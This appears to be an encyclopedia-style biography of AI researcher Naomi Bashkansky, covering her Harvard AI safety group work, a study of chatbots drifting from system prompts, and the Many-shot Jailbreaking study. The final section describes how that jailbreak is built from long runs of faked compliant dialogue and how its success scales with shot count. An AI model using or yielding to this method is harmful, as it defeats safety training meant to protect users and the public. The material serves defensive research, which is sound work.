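# Naomi Bashkansky: student AI safety organizing and the many-shot jailbreaking study

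## Who Naomi Bashkansky is and what she has argued about AI

Naomi Bashkansky (born 2003) is an American AI researcher and former competitive chess player. In AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, she is known mainly for helping to run Harvard University's student AI safety group from 2022 and for co-writing *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). That study, by Cem Anil and 33 colleagues, was led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. She worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from January 2025 until July 2026, when she left for Conduit, a startup trying to turn brain activity into text.

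The study concerns language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore hold a conversation or write code. Developers give these models safety training, which is fine-tuning that teaches them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. An input can be no longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The student group mainly did field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and training them rather than doing the research itself.

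### From chess to OpenAI and Conduit

Bashkansky grew up in Washington State and played tournament chess from age 5 to 15, according to 智东西's *00后天才少女官宣，已离开openAI加入脑机接口创企* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on her blog and X posts. She won the world school championship for girls under 13 and the North American title for girls under 20, as Ynetnews reports in *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text*. At 14 she became a Woman International Master, one rank below Woman Grandmaster.

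Bashkansky first came across the idea of superhuman AI at 12 and took it for amusing internet speculation. She began to take it seriously at Harvard, where she started studying computer science at 18, in the class of 2025. A course there introduced her to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and she read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that outthink people. In a December 2022 answer on the forum LessWrong, she described herself as a sophomore who helped run the Harvard group. She wrote that she expected the Boston area to become a hub for alignment work and meant to help make it one. The many-shot study came out while she was still a student. Its author list includes Harvard among the institutions, so her authorship doesn't show that she worked at Anthropic.

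After briefly working on AI policy, she took leave from Harvard in January 2025 and joined OpenAI's alignment team as a resident researcher. 智东西 reports that, besides doing research, she helped make the company's onboarding material on artificial general intelligence, worked on the alignment team's blog and advised the AI Resilience arm of the OpenAI Foundation. None of the press accounts of her departure mentions a research result from those eighteen months. The blog is the easiest part of her work there for outsiders to look at.

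In *Announcing*, the December 2025 LessWrong post that introduced OpenAI's new blog, Bashkansky wrote that she had found more safety research inside the company than she expected. Much of it was too short or too informal for OpenAI's main blog and had no other outlet. *Hello World*, the new blog's first entry, compares the blog to a lab notebook for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper.

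The opening line of that entry originally described research on how to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. A LessWrong commenter immediately complained that they had hoped a safety team would first ask whether anyone can do this safely at all. OpenAI agreed in a reply that nobody should build such systems if there is no safe way to, and amended the text. A safety researcher at the company also argued that the practical way to find out whether it can be done safely is to study one actual path as the company follows it, but admitted that this is riskier than settling the question beforehand.

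Bashkansky resigned on 23 July 2026 and started at Conduit the next day. CTech's *23-year-old OpenAI researcher and chess prodigy joins startup chasing AI telepathy* calls her both a co-founder and a founding researcher. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) calls herself a founding researcher and names two other people as the co-founders. She left for the company's ambition, the people and the freedom. Ynetnews quotes her as saying that at OpenAI "you can only work on a narrow slice of The Problem". She also thinks Conduit could be worth more than a trillion dollars if it becomes a general platform for reading from and writing to the brain. Her forecasts about thought-based computing therefore concern her employer's product.

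### How chatbots lose hold of their instructions

Bashkansky's best-documented technical work before OpenAI is about a common problem with chatbots, which often stop following instructions from the start of a conversation as it goes on. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure this. She is the third of seven authors, with Harvard as her listed affiliation. The project dates from the autumn of 2023, when she worked on it with the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg and the graduate student Kenneth Li. Her account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts the test prompts.

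The instructions are system prompts, which a developer places ahead of the conversation, such as "Always reply in French." The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. One copy played the user and the other was the chatbot under test. At each round of the finished transcript, the researchers replaced the user's line with a probe question and had the tested copy answer afresh. For the French instruction, the probe asked what to do in London as a tourist, and a few lines of code scored the reply between 0 and 1 by how confident a language detector was that it was French. Because code scores the replies, no human judge or second AI model has to decide whether the chatbot obeyed.

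The full benchmark has 100 system prompts of five kinds: multiple-choice answers, a character to play, a format for the answer, facts to remember and a language to speak. Across 200 conversations between randomly paired prompts, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within the eight rounds, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 drifted too. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction. A chatbot told to speak French, for example, might slowly become joyful when talking to one told to be happy. Drift occurred even when the partner had no system prompt.

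Li and colleagues attribute the effect to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the type of network behind these models) weighs all earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights sum to 1, and π is the share that falls on the system prompt. If the model spread its attention evenly, π would equal the length of the prompt divided by the length of the whole text so far, and would shrink smoothly as the text grew. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, however, they found that π stayed nearly flat while the chatbot was producing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They explain this pattern with a simplified mathematical model in which the tokens the chatbot generates stay inside a narrow region around the system prompt's own representations, while text from the other speaker comes from outside that region and widens it.

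This shows that falling attention and drift occur together, and the paper draws no stronger conclusion from it. The attention measurements also come from a much smaller model than the main drift curves. The remedy, split-softmax, is a better test of whether falling attention causes drift, because it changes the attention directly. It raises π, the system prompt's share of attention, to a power k between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention on everything else so that the total is still 1. With k at one half, a system prompt that had 4 percent of the attention gets 20 percent.

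Boosting the prompt in this way reduced drift, but stronger interventions also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The researchers therefore compared methods at settings that lowered MMLU scores equally. Split-softmax did at least as well as two alternatives. One repeats the system prompt during the conversation, which worked better in the later turns but uses up the context window. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. It worked very well in the first round but less well afterward. The comparison used only twenty pairings of five system prompts. This kind of remedy might also help whatever the cause of the drift, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

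The result matters most for safety when a developer has put the safety rules in the system prompt, because a chatbot that drifts from those rules becomes easier to jailbreak. The many-shot study also examines how a long text affects restraints set earlier, but those restraints come from safety training and are stored in the model's weights. Li and colleagues tested two models that are now old, so their rates of drift are weak evidence about current systems.

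### Machines that might deceive

In March 2024, Bashkansky told Harvard Magazine that the AI models of the day were "not so scary", but that in 5, 10 or 15 years they could become more agentic, able to make decisions and act by themselves. She said it would then be important to ask "how do we make sure that AI is not deceiving humans?" The profile, *Strategic Planning*, also covers her role as the Harvard group's director of technical programs.

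Her timeline was too slow, since by August 2026 coding agents were ordinary enough that she could build a forecast around one. Her reasoning has held up better. A chatbot can give a misleading answer, but the user may be able to check it, whereas an agent acts on its own over many steps and its user often has little to go on besides the agent's own report. If that report might be false, the user needs other evidence, which is the appeal of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an output. The magazine names interpretability as her particular interest. Her Hugging Face account has a small interpretability project from October 2023, a sparse autoencoder, which is a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret one at a time.

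The drift study is also somewhat relevant here. Harvard Magazine points out that the chatbots stopped following instructions without telling their users. Even if the chatbots had no intent to deceive, a user who trusted the system prompt would have been wrong, and would have found out only by probing.

### Directing AI by thought

Her 2026 post starts with another complaint, that people are struggling to keep up with their machines. Bashkansky predicts that within a couple of years, people will communicate with AI mainly by thought. She describes three scenes that she considers optimistic but highly plausible.

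In 2027 she sits at Conduit wearing a headband and reviews what Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has done since the day before. The labels on a plot confuse her, a paragraph annoys her and some symbols make her curious. Every ten seconds Conduit's model turns these reactions into written instructions and sends them to Codex, which assigns each one to a subagent. She never spells out the words in her head. By 2030 AI companies have trained their models to take Conduit's encoded signals directly, without converting them to text, so she can send mental images. Conduit has also begun work on implants and on writing to the brain. By 2035 the AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb".

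The evidence she offers is a trend. Conduit records people's brain activity from outside the skull, on hardware she declines to specify, and trains a model to predict text close in meaning to what they were writing at the time. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. It rises, she reports, in a straight line against the logarithm of the hours of data:

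similarity ≈ a + b × log(hours)

Each doubling of the data therefore adds the same gain, and the next gain always requires as much new data as Conduit has gathered so far. She doesn't give a, b or the current score alongside the claim, so a reader cannot work out how many doublings separate today's model from the 2027 scene. Closeness in meaning is also a loose standard for commands, because "delete the old plots" and "keep the old plots" can lie near each other in such a space. Bashkansky places the technology in its "GPT-2 era", a reference to OpenAI's 2019 language model.

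She answers that decoding need not be perfect. A noisy GPS signal becomes useful once a map and a planned route fill in what is missing, and a language model and the context of the task would do the same here. The comparison also suggests a weakness, since navigation software that relies on the planned route can keep showing a driver on it for a while after a wrong turn.

She welcomes all this because she sees it as "literally a human-in-the-loop vision of the future", in which AI empowers people rather than replacing them. She allows that society may choose to limit how superhuman its AIs become. But a faster channel from person to machine may not give the person more control over what the machine does.

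The headband helps when the problem is misunderstanding. Going without it in 2030, she writes, feels like talking to a superpowered alien that is trying its best to help but isn't sure what she wants. Getting more information about her wishes sooner would prevent many of its mistakes. But her question in 2024 was about machines that might not be trying to help. A deceptive assistant does not lack information about what its user wants, and a live feed of her confusion and annoyance would teach it which explanations satisfy her.

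Control also depends on checking what the agent produces. In the 2027 scene, the agent has worked for more than a day, and she spends about ten seconds each on its plot, prose and notation. The headband lets her give orders faster, but she can still check the results only as fast as she can read. With auto-send on, it also sends orders she hasn't decided to give. While she makes coffee, a passing thought about lunch with a job candidate leads Codex to decide that a plot needs updating. Codex is responding to her signals, but nobody has asked for her approval. A confirmation step would let her approve orders again, but would sacrifice some of the speed that makes the device attractive.

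In the 2027 version, there is still a list of instructions in plain English, which she could read afterward and compare with what she had meant. The 2030 version also loses that record, because encoded thoughts go straight to the AI, and this leaves interpretability researchers with one more thing to explain. Writing to the brain might improve communication from the AI back to her, since she wants to feel what her Codex feels, but the system would then be shaping the impressions by which she judges it.

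Other critics worry about who else gains control. In the LessWrong discussion of *Don’t build mindreading*, one writer argues that governments could gradually impose mind-reading on civil servants, soldiers and staff at leading research labs, and that the public would have no real way to stop them. Nicholas Decker, in *No, we should not develop telepathy*, doubts that the decoding will ever work perfectly but expects it to improve as long as funding continues, and thinks a working version would be the greatest aid to totalitarianism ever invented. A human-in-the-loop design does not answer either objection, because a device that sends a person's wishes to a machine also makes them available to whoever controls the machine.

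## Starting and running a student AI safety group

Alexander Davies founded the Harvard AI Safety Team, later called the AI Safety Student Team, in the spring of 2022, when Bashkansky was in her first year. Davies had begun doing machine-learning research and had come across arguments that powerful AI might seriously endanger humanity. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that he wanted the kind of research community he had lacked when he first got interested.

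The fullest account of the group's methods is *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a late-2022 post that its organizers wrote with those of a partner student group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). Bashkansky's LessWrong profile lists it among her posts, so she is one of its authors. The only activity it credits to her by name is the weekly social at the Harvard group's office, where newcomers could mingle with people who knew the field. An organizer who answered questions under the post thought that social events didn't matter much for promising new members. But when organizers from several universities later voted on socials at a workshop, all of them wanted one every week or two.

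In a LessWrong answer in December 2022, Bashkansky advised a student who had just got into Harvard and was wondering which college would be best for technical alignment. She thought MIT's classes prepared students somewhat better but took more time. In her experience, a quick email to the professor was enough to get around Harvard's prerequisites, and she was taking a graduate class herself. She still thought it was worth putting a little effort into applying to MIT, Stanford and perhaps Harvey Mudd, in case one of them suited the student much better. She also offered to introduce the student to people in the group.

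Later, as director of technical programs, she helped run a semester-long introductory reading group on technical safety research, according to Harvard Magazine. She also led a weekend machine-learning course for members who needed more technical skills to do research.

### How the organizers recruited and taught

In the autumn of 2022, a circle of about 15 students who read papers together once a week grew into the two groups within three months. Most of the work went into the introductory fellowship, a semester-long reading group that teaches the basics of AI safety.

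The organizers wanted students with technical backgrounds, so they advertised on the mailing lists, course sites and Slack channels of advanced computer science and mathematics classes. They also asked well-connected members to message their friends, often people they did problem sets with.

Their invitations presented alignment as an interesting and extremely important technical problem. They didn't want people to join only out of fear of human extinction or because of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. They discussed what advanced AI might do to humanity in the meetings. Organizers elsewhere have since put more emphasis on raising this at the start, and nearly everyone who voted at the later workshop thought that advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risks.

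Participants read printed copies of the texts during meetings, while eating. The organizers had adapted AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo, extending it from seven weekly 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings. This nearly doubled the meeting time but left no homework. The organizers found that participants understood the texts much better and discussed them better while they were fresh, and the longer meetings didn't seem to tire anyone. When a reading didn't work well with groups that met early in the week, the organizers tried to replace it before later groups met. They sometimes gave different groups different texts to see which worked.

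All but one of the reading group leaders had done research on the topic, and most were PhD students. The organizers think this made the teaching better and the program more credible. It also meant that ordinary members rarely got to teach newcomers, though they might have learned a good deal from doing so.

The Harvard group's office gave members a place to work and eat between meetings, and the organizers believe many conversations with newcomers would not have happened without it. Two retreats brought together 85 people, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit Redwood Research. Several participants at each said afterward that they were significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. The organizers also put the most interested and technically skilled students in touch with professional researchers, because newer students often named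 such conversations as a reason for getting more involved.

A research program paired 20 students with mentors. An organizer guessed that it had six to ten projects under way and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organizer saw the program mostly as training and had told students that some of the projects probably wouldn't help alignment at all. The organizer recommended that a new group at the University of Southern California, which had no experienced mentors, teach machine-learning skills instead, since a badly mentored project can discourage students from the whole field.

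### Where students dropped out

More than 230 people applied to the introductory fellowship, and about 130 enrolled, in 13 groups of about ten. About 60 of those who enrolled, or 46 percent, were still attending when the organizers wrote. These figures combine Harvard and MIT. MIT's programs lost significantly more people, so Harvard's rate was probably above 46 percent. The reading groups on AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop AI) kept 14 of 15 participants, but a commenter suspected that most of them already cared about the subject.

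All this took more than a dozen organizers, each working over ten hours a week. That comes to at least two organizer hours a week for each person who stayed in the fellowship, though some of that time went into running the retreats and the office. The organizers acknowledged that smaller groups couldn't match this and thought it important to make one or two programs very good before expanding.

The organizers weren't sure why MIT did worse. MAIA had no office and met in scattered classrooms, but it also started later in the term, fewer of its participants came with friends, and MIT students may dislike reading groups. Because any of these could have contributed, the comparison can't show how much an office helps, though the organizers were confident that the lack of one had hurt MAIA and planned to open one at MIT.

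Experienced members at both universities got less attention than beginners. The organizers had planned to spend more of the term on machine-learning skills and research, but they had more good applicants than they expected. The research program didn't start until late October, and MAIA held no advanced meetings until late in the term. Established members had little to do besides the weekly meetings and the retreats.

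The order of the curriculum was another mistake. Many participants liked the recent interpretability work best, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left. The organizers planned to move it earlier, though one of them also saw a benefit in the old order. A course on AI attracts some people who are excited about AI but don't care much about safety, and several opening weeks on safety give them a chance to leave before they learn skills they might use to make AI more powerful. Teaching the technical material earlier would probably keep more students, including more who don't care much about safety.

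Some organizers would emphasize practical work even more than Bashkansky's weekend course did. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* argues that discussion may suit people who want to do conceptual research, while machine-learning students probably prefer projects and skill-building. It cites a project-heavy curriculum at the University of Southern California that attracted 30 students with strong machine-learning backgrounds in its first semester.

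### What the group can show for its work

In March 2023, the group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and roughly 50 other students were in the fellowship, according to The Harvard Crimson. A year later, the group had grown to about 60 undergraduate and graduate students, according to Harvard Magazine.

It also received unusually large sums for a student club. Most of its known funding came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, through a nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. One grant of $387,741 covered outreach and education, including support for the Harvard and MIT groups, and another of $550,000 was for educating Harvard students about AI safety. In October 2024 the two groups received $1,170,000 for operating costs, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024). Grants of this size show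 that a funder thought highly of the groups, but they don't measure how effective the groups were.

*AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) counts more than 24 technical papers and governance works that members of the AI Safety Student Team had released since June 2024. One undergraduate contributed to a method that interrupts a language model when signs of harmful content appear in its internal activity. But the count also includes three papers on MRI scans by a postdoctoral researcher, and the group acknowledges that many members already knew how to do research when they joined.

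None of this shows what members would have done without the group. A student who was already heading for safety research adds as much to the list of papers as one the group brought into the field. For comparison, the group could have checked a few years later how many of the hundred or so people who applied in 2022 but didn't enroll had gone into safety work. This would have been a rough test, because the applicants who enrolled probably differed from the others to begin with.

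Arb Research, a consultancy, surveyed former participants in another training program, AI Safety Camp, to estimate how many had become safety researchers because of it. Its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* gives a preferred estimate of 7.9 percent. If nobody who ignored the survey became a safety researcher because of the camp, the figure falls to 4 people out of 249, or 1.6 percent.

For student groups the nearest equivalent is a model built for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and published in July 2023 as *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. It covers an expensive group at a top university, similar to those at Harvard and MIT. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial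 robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). For each participant,

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt, for t from 0 to 60 years

where s converts the person's likely career into a number of research scientists and a is ability. Inside the integral, h is time spent on research, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity, d the discount on later work and q the chance of still being in AI. The benefit of a program is this total with the program minus the total without it.

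In the simplest worked example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and 58 years of work ahead. The program leads all of them to choose topics relevant to safety, which none would have chosen otherwise. The gain is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars. With every adjustment included, a student group costing $350,000 yields 50 QARYs, or about 140 per million. Funding a very able scientist to work on a safety topic for a year yields 170 per million, and funding a PhD student for five years yields 35.

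These figures depend heavily on the discount rate. The modelers value research 20 percent less for each year of delay, so a year of work done a decade from now counts for about a tenth of one done today. At very high discount rates, the student group ranks first among the four student programs they compared, because some of its members are PhD students who will soon be producing research. At very low rates, it ties for last. The bigger problem is that the modelers had to guess one of the model's inputs, the careers members would have had without the group, and they say that most of their assumptions followed "a short moment of thought". The model is useful for seeing which guesses matter, but not for finding out whether the Harvard group changed its members' careers.

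Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, who named involvement in a university group more often than any other influence on their careers. This is better evidence than a count of papers, since the respondents were judging what had influenced them. But the survey leaves out everyone who joined a group and then went into other work, and some of those who credit a group might have entered the field another way a year later.

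### Duty and pressure

Gabriel Wu, another member of the class of 2025, told Harvard Magazine about a conversation with Bashkansky in 2023. He admitted to her that he couldn't see himself leaving his path, which probably led to an academic career. As he remembers it, she replied that academia might be more comfortable but that working for change was "your duty as one of the few people in the world" with the power to bring it about. She reasoned that talented computer science students at a top university, starting their careers while machine learning was developing so fast, had a rare ability to influence it. Wu went on to direct the group and plan a career in AI safety.

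The argument assumes that talent brings obligations, that advanced AI poses a grave danger, and that one more able student would reduce that danger rather than help a company build stronger systems. Someone who accepts the first assumption but doubts either of the others could meet that obligation by going into medicine instead. Wu's story is secondhand and probably compressed, but it is the most direct testimony available that someone in the group changed another member's plans.

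Critics worry about this kind of influence. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group says he came home from a retreat convinced that AI safety mattered most, after hearing almost everyone there say so. He argues that newcomers at retreats hear confident claims about subjects they know little about and have no time to check them. Those who agree are met with approval, he says, while those who disagree have to explain themselves. He admits doing the same to others. When two students with no background in AI finished his introductory course believing that AI safety was the most pressing problem, he pushed them toward conferences and workshops and didn't follow up with the other students. He knew Columbia best, and suspected that he was overestimating how much discussion leaders change people's minds.

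Students who join an AI safety group like Harvard's know what its organizers believe, which is an advantage over the Columbia critic's group. One reply to his post recommended giving AI safety its own movement so that effective altruism could stay open to other answers. Another commenter objected that people who choose AI safety on effective altruist grounds shouldn't have to organize somewhere else. Separating the two doesn't reduce the pressure at retreats, though. The Harvard and MIT organizers judged their retreats a success partly because participants left more likely to choose careers in alignment, but by the critic's account, a retreat could produce that result whether or not the arguments were good.

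*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a 2023 post, applies the criticism to AI safety groups. Participants may skim the readings, defer to the discussion leader and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments. The post suggests remedies including reading during meetings, asking participants to summarize an argument before discussing it, and inviting them to disagree. The Harvard group was already setting aside time to read during meetings. Its expert discussion leaders probably both helped and hurt, since a PhD student in the field can spot a bad argument but is harder for a newcomer to contradict. The post also gives reasons to worry less, including that people may do useful safety research without having their own complete case for why it matters.

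Outsiders have also objected to the money and the isolation. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, put student leaders' pay at up to $80,000 a year and named Harvard among the campuses with student AI safety groups. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's work on ethical AI, complained that the movement had pulled the conversation away from harms AI was already doing. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, thought its online forums had replaced expert review and were cutting out academia. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' distrust of the field to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

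An Open Philanthropy employee responded to the Post's figures in a comment on *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. Less than 5 percent of the nearly half a billion dollars the Post mentioned had gone to student activities. The $80,000 was for someone organizing full-time in an expensive city, and most grants to organizers were much smaller. A typical group spent about $7,500 on food, books, software and an annual retreat. This may be a fair defense of most groups, but it doesn't fit Harvard and MIT, whose 2024 grant for operating costs was more than 150 times that amount. On present harms, the employee argued that algorithmic bias and AI catastrophes share a cause, the difficulty of getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend, so some of the same safeguards may help with both.

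### Less time, more groups and a Harvard course

Student groups produce researchers slowly, and many organizers now expect AI to take over much of the research soon. By early 2025 some were advising groups to focus on graduate students and others who could contribute within two or three years, and to steer technical students who needed longer toward governance. Organizers at Georgia Tech planned to spend less time training new undergraduates, who would soon pick up the skills elsewhere. A commenter on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* replied that a first research project can save a very junior student about a year, but estimated that reaching a good research organization would still take at least three years in total.

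Kairos, a field-building nonprofit, now funds most of these groups. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its program for university groups and passed most of the AI safety ones to Kairos. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes the replacement, which offers organizers money and mentoring. Kairos (2026) reports that the fellowship has grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100, and that it has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for its next two years. Kairos found about 80 people who took full-time safety jobs after its programs, and believes that a large fraction did so mainly because of them. It used to think that its most promising people needed one to three years to make a difference, and now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the faster pace mostly to a stronger sense of urgency, and its examples include people dropping out of university.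 A student who accepts a weak argument now stands to lose more than in 2022, when the next step was usually another reading group.

Chin and Rodskog want many more groups. By their count, only 37 of the top 100 American universities have one, and with Kairos's support they are looking for students who could start groups at the rest. In *Help re-start AI safety at UPenn*, Hazem (2026) thanked their initiative for pushing organizers at the University of Pennsylvania to begin. But Harvard's methods may not work as well elsewhere, because they relied on PhD students and nearby researchers. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a group at the University of British Columbia, which had no faculty interested in AI safety and no significant safety organization in its city. The organizers found that members rarely believed in the cause strongly enough to train without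 pay.

Harvard itself has taken on part of the student group's job. In 2024 Wu complained that no Harvard class covered AI safety as the group understood it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak announced one in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) and taught it that autumn, with places open to MIT students too. Of the 65 students, 44 returned evaluations, and the 35 who gave the course an overall rating scored it 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.99 for the department (Harvard FAS, 2025). One of the Harvard group's organizers enrolled, hoping to learn about threats he had overlooked, as he explains in a post by Jay, Natalia and Atticus, *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*. Barak's page for the graduate-level course, *CS 2881R* (2025), lists proofs, probability, information theory and basic machine learning as prerequisites, so beginners still need somewhere else to start.

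## Measuring how long prompts weaken safety training

At the start of 2023, a typical language model could take in about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. Within about a year, some models could take in a million or more, the length of several long novels. A longer context window lets people give a model more documents, code and worked examples, and models usually get better at a task as they see more examples of it. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues asked whether examples can also weaken safety training, so that a model that normally refuses a harmful request will comply after a very long run of examples in which an assistant complied.

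The attack puts a long invented conversation into a single prompt, in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another. The attacker's real request comes last. Each invented exchange is called a shot. Other researchers had already tried this with a handful of shots, and longer context windows made hundreds possible. The basic form of the attack requires a developer's programming interface, because chat sites like ChatGPT don't let users insert a made-up history.

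### The models and the tests

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70B), and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. They left out Google's models because outsiders couldn't get the probabilities required for one of the measures. Most of the experiments used only Claude 2.0.

The researchers looked at three kinds of behavior. For harmful requests, they used about 10,000 questions that break AI companies' usage policies. For personality, they used yes-or-no questions that test whether a model gives answers typical of psychopathy, narcissism and similar traits. For insults, they took 568 ordinary questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, and checked whether the model answered them rudely.

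One measure was the share of answers that were harmful. For the harmful requests, Claude 2.0 judged the answers after seeing about a dozen labeled examples, and it agreed with human labels on about 98 percent of 2,000 test cases.

For the other measure, the researchers took a harmful answer written in advance and calculated the probability that the model would give it. The negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0 when the answer is certain, 1 when its probability is 37 percent and about 4 when its probability is 2 percent, so a lower number means a more successful attack. This measure can detect a rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, which a count of harmful answers would almost certainly miss.

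### More examples, more harmful answers

These are the percentages of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully, as Anil and colleagues report them:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

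With eight shots, the safety training almost always prevented harmful responses, so a developer who tested only short prompts would have seen nothing wrong. The rates of harmful responses were still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens.

The other behaviors took fewer shots. Claude 2.0 gave insulting answers more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90 percent of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave psychopathic answers roughly 100 percent of the time after about 128 shots. The comparison between companies is based on these personality questions, and answering yes to one is very different from giving someone usable instructions for a crime. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence that the other companies' models would have given dangerous help.

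The researchers give no error bars. They argue that, with a fixed computing budget, showing the same trend on many datasets was more useful than measuring one precisely. The rates in the table are all multiples of 1/256, so each probably comes from 256 questions. That would make the standard error about 3 percentage points for rates near 50 percent. The rise from 8 shots to 205 is far too large to be noise, but noise could easily explain the gap between the deceptive and discriminatory categories at 205 shots.

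A separate part of the team repeated the test with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on Claude 2.0 in 31 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for the best attack HarmBench's creators had tried on that model. The repeat is a useful check against programming mistakes, though co-authors of the study ran it.

### The power law

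The negative log-likelihood fell in a regular way as the number of shots grew. Anil and colleagues describe it with this formula, in which MSJ stands for many-shot jailbreaking:

−E[log P(harmful resp. | n-shot MSJ)] = C n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n shots, and E is the average over many questions and prompts, so the left side is the average negative log-likelihood. C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the floor it approaches as n grows. When K is 0, the formula is a pure power law, which is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes.

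An invented example shows what this means for the probabilities. Suppose that C is 8, α is one half and K is 0, so that the negative log-likelihood is 8 divided by the square root of n:

| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Every time the number of shots quadruples, the negative log-likelihood halves. (The "typical" probability is the geometric mean across questions, because the logarithms are averaged.) The formula is useful in practice because the last two rows can be calculated from the first two. A developer could use short prompts to estimate how long a prompt would have to be to overcome the model's safety training.

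The example fits yes-or-no questions best. A long answer has a tiny probability even when the attack works, because the probabilities of all its tokens are multiplied together. For the harmful requests, Claude 2.0's negative log-likelihoods were in the hundreds, so it would practically never produce those exact answers. It gave other harmful answers up to 73 percent of the time. The curve for these requests shows that the examples have a growing effect, but it doesn't show how often the model gives harmful answers.

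The formula also fails at zero shots, where it gives an infinite value. The researchers tried a bounded version that replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant. This version fit the psychopathy results better at small numbers of shots, but they note that it might fit well simply because it has an extra parameter.

### Is this ordinary in-context learning?

A model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a list of English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate the next word too. Anthropic's plain-language account of the study, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning.

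The main evidence is a comparison with harmless tasks. The researchers gave the base model behind Claude 2.0, before any fine-tuning, growing numbers of examples from six question-answering and reasoning datasets. The negative log-likelihood of the right answers also followed power laws. If the same mechanism produces both curves, it will be hard to stop a model from learning harmful patterns in a prompt without making it worse at learning useful ones.

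Two curves can have the same shape for different reasons, though, and Anil and colleagues call this only "some evidence" of a shared mechanism. They also built a simplified mathematical model in which one part of the network averages information from all the shots. The variance of an average over n random examples shrinks as 1/n, and the attack's expected success rate then approaches its limit at the same pace. This shows that a simple mechanism can produce a power law, but they didn't look for that mechanism inside a real language model. The simplified model also fixes the exponent for the success rate at 1, so by itself it doesn't explain why the measured exponents vary with the size of the language model.

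Later work makes the link to in-context learning more plausible. *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) reproduces the effect in a small transformer that handles numbers rather than language. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the model to cap its outputs at a threshold. They then gave it prompts containing examples without the cap. The more of these examples a prompt contained, the more often the model exceeded the threshold. So the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to harmful content.

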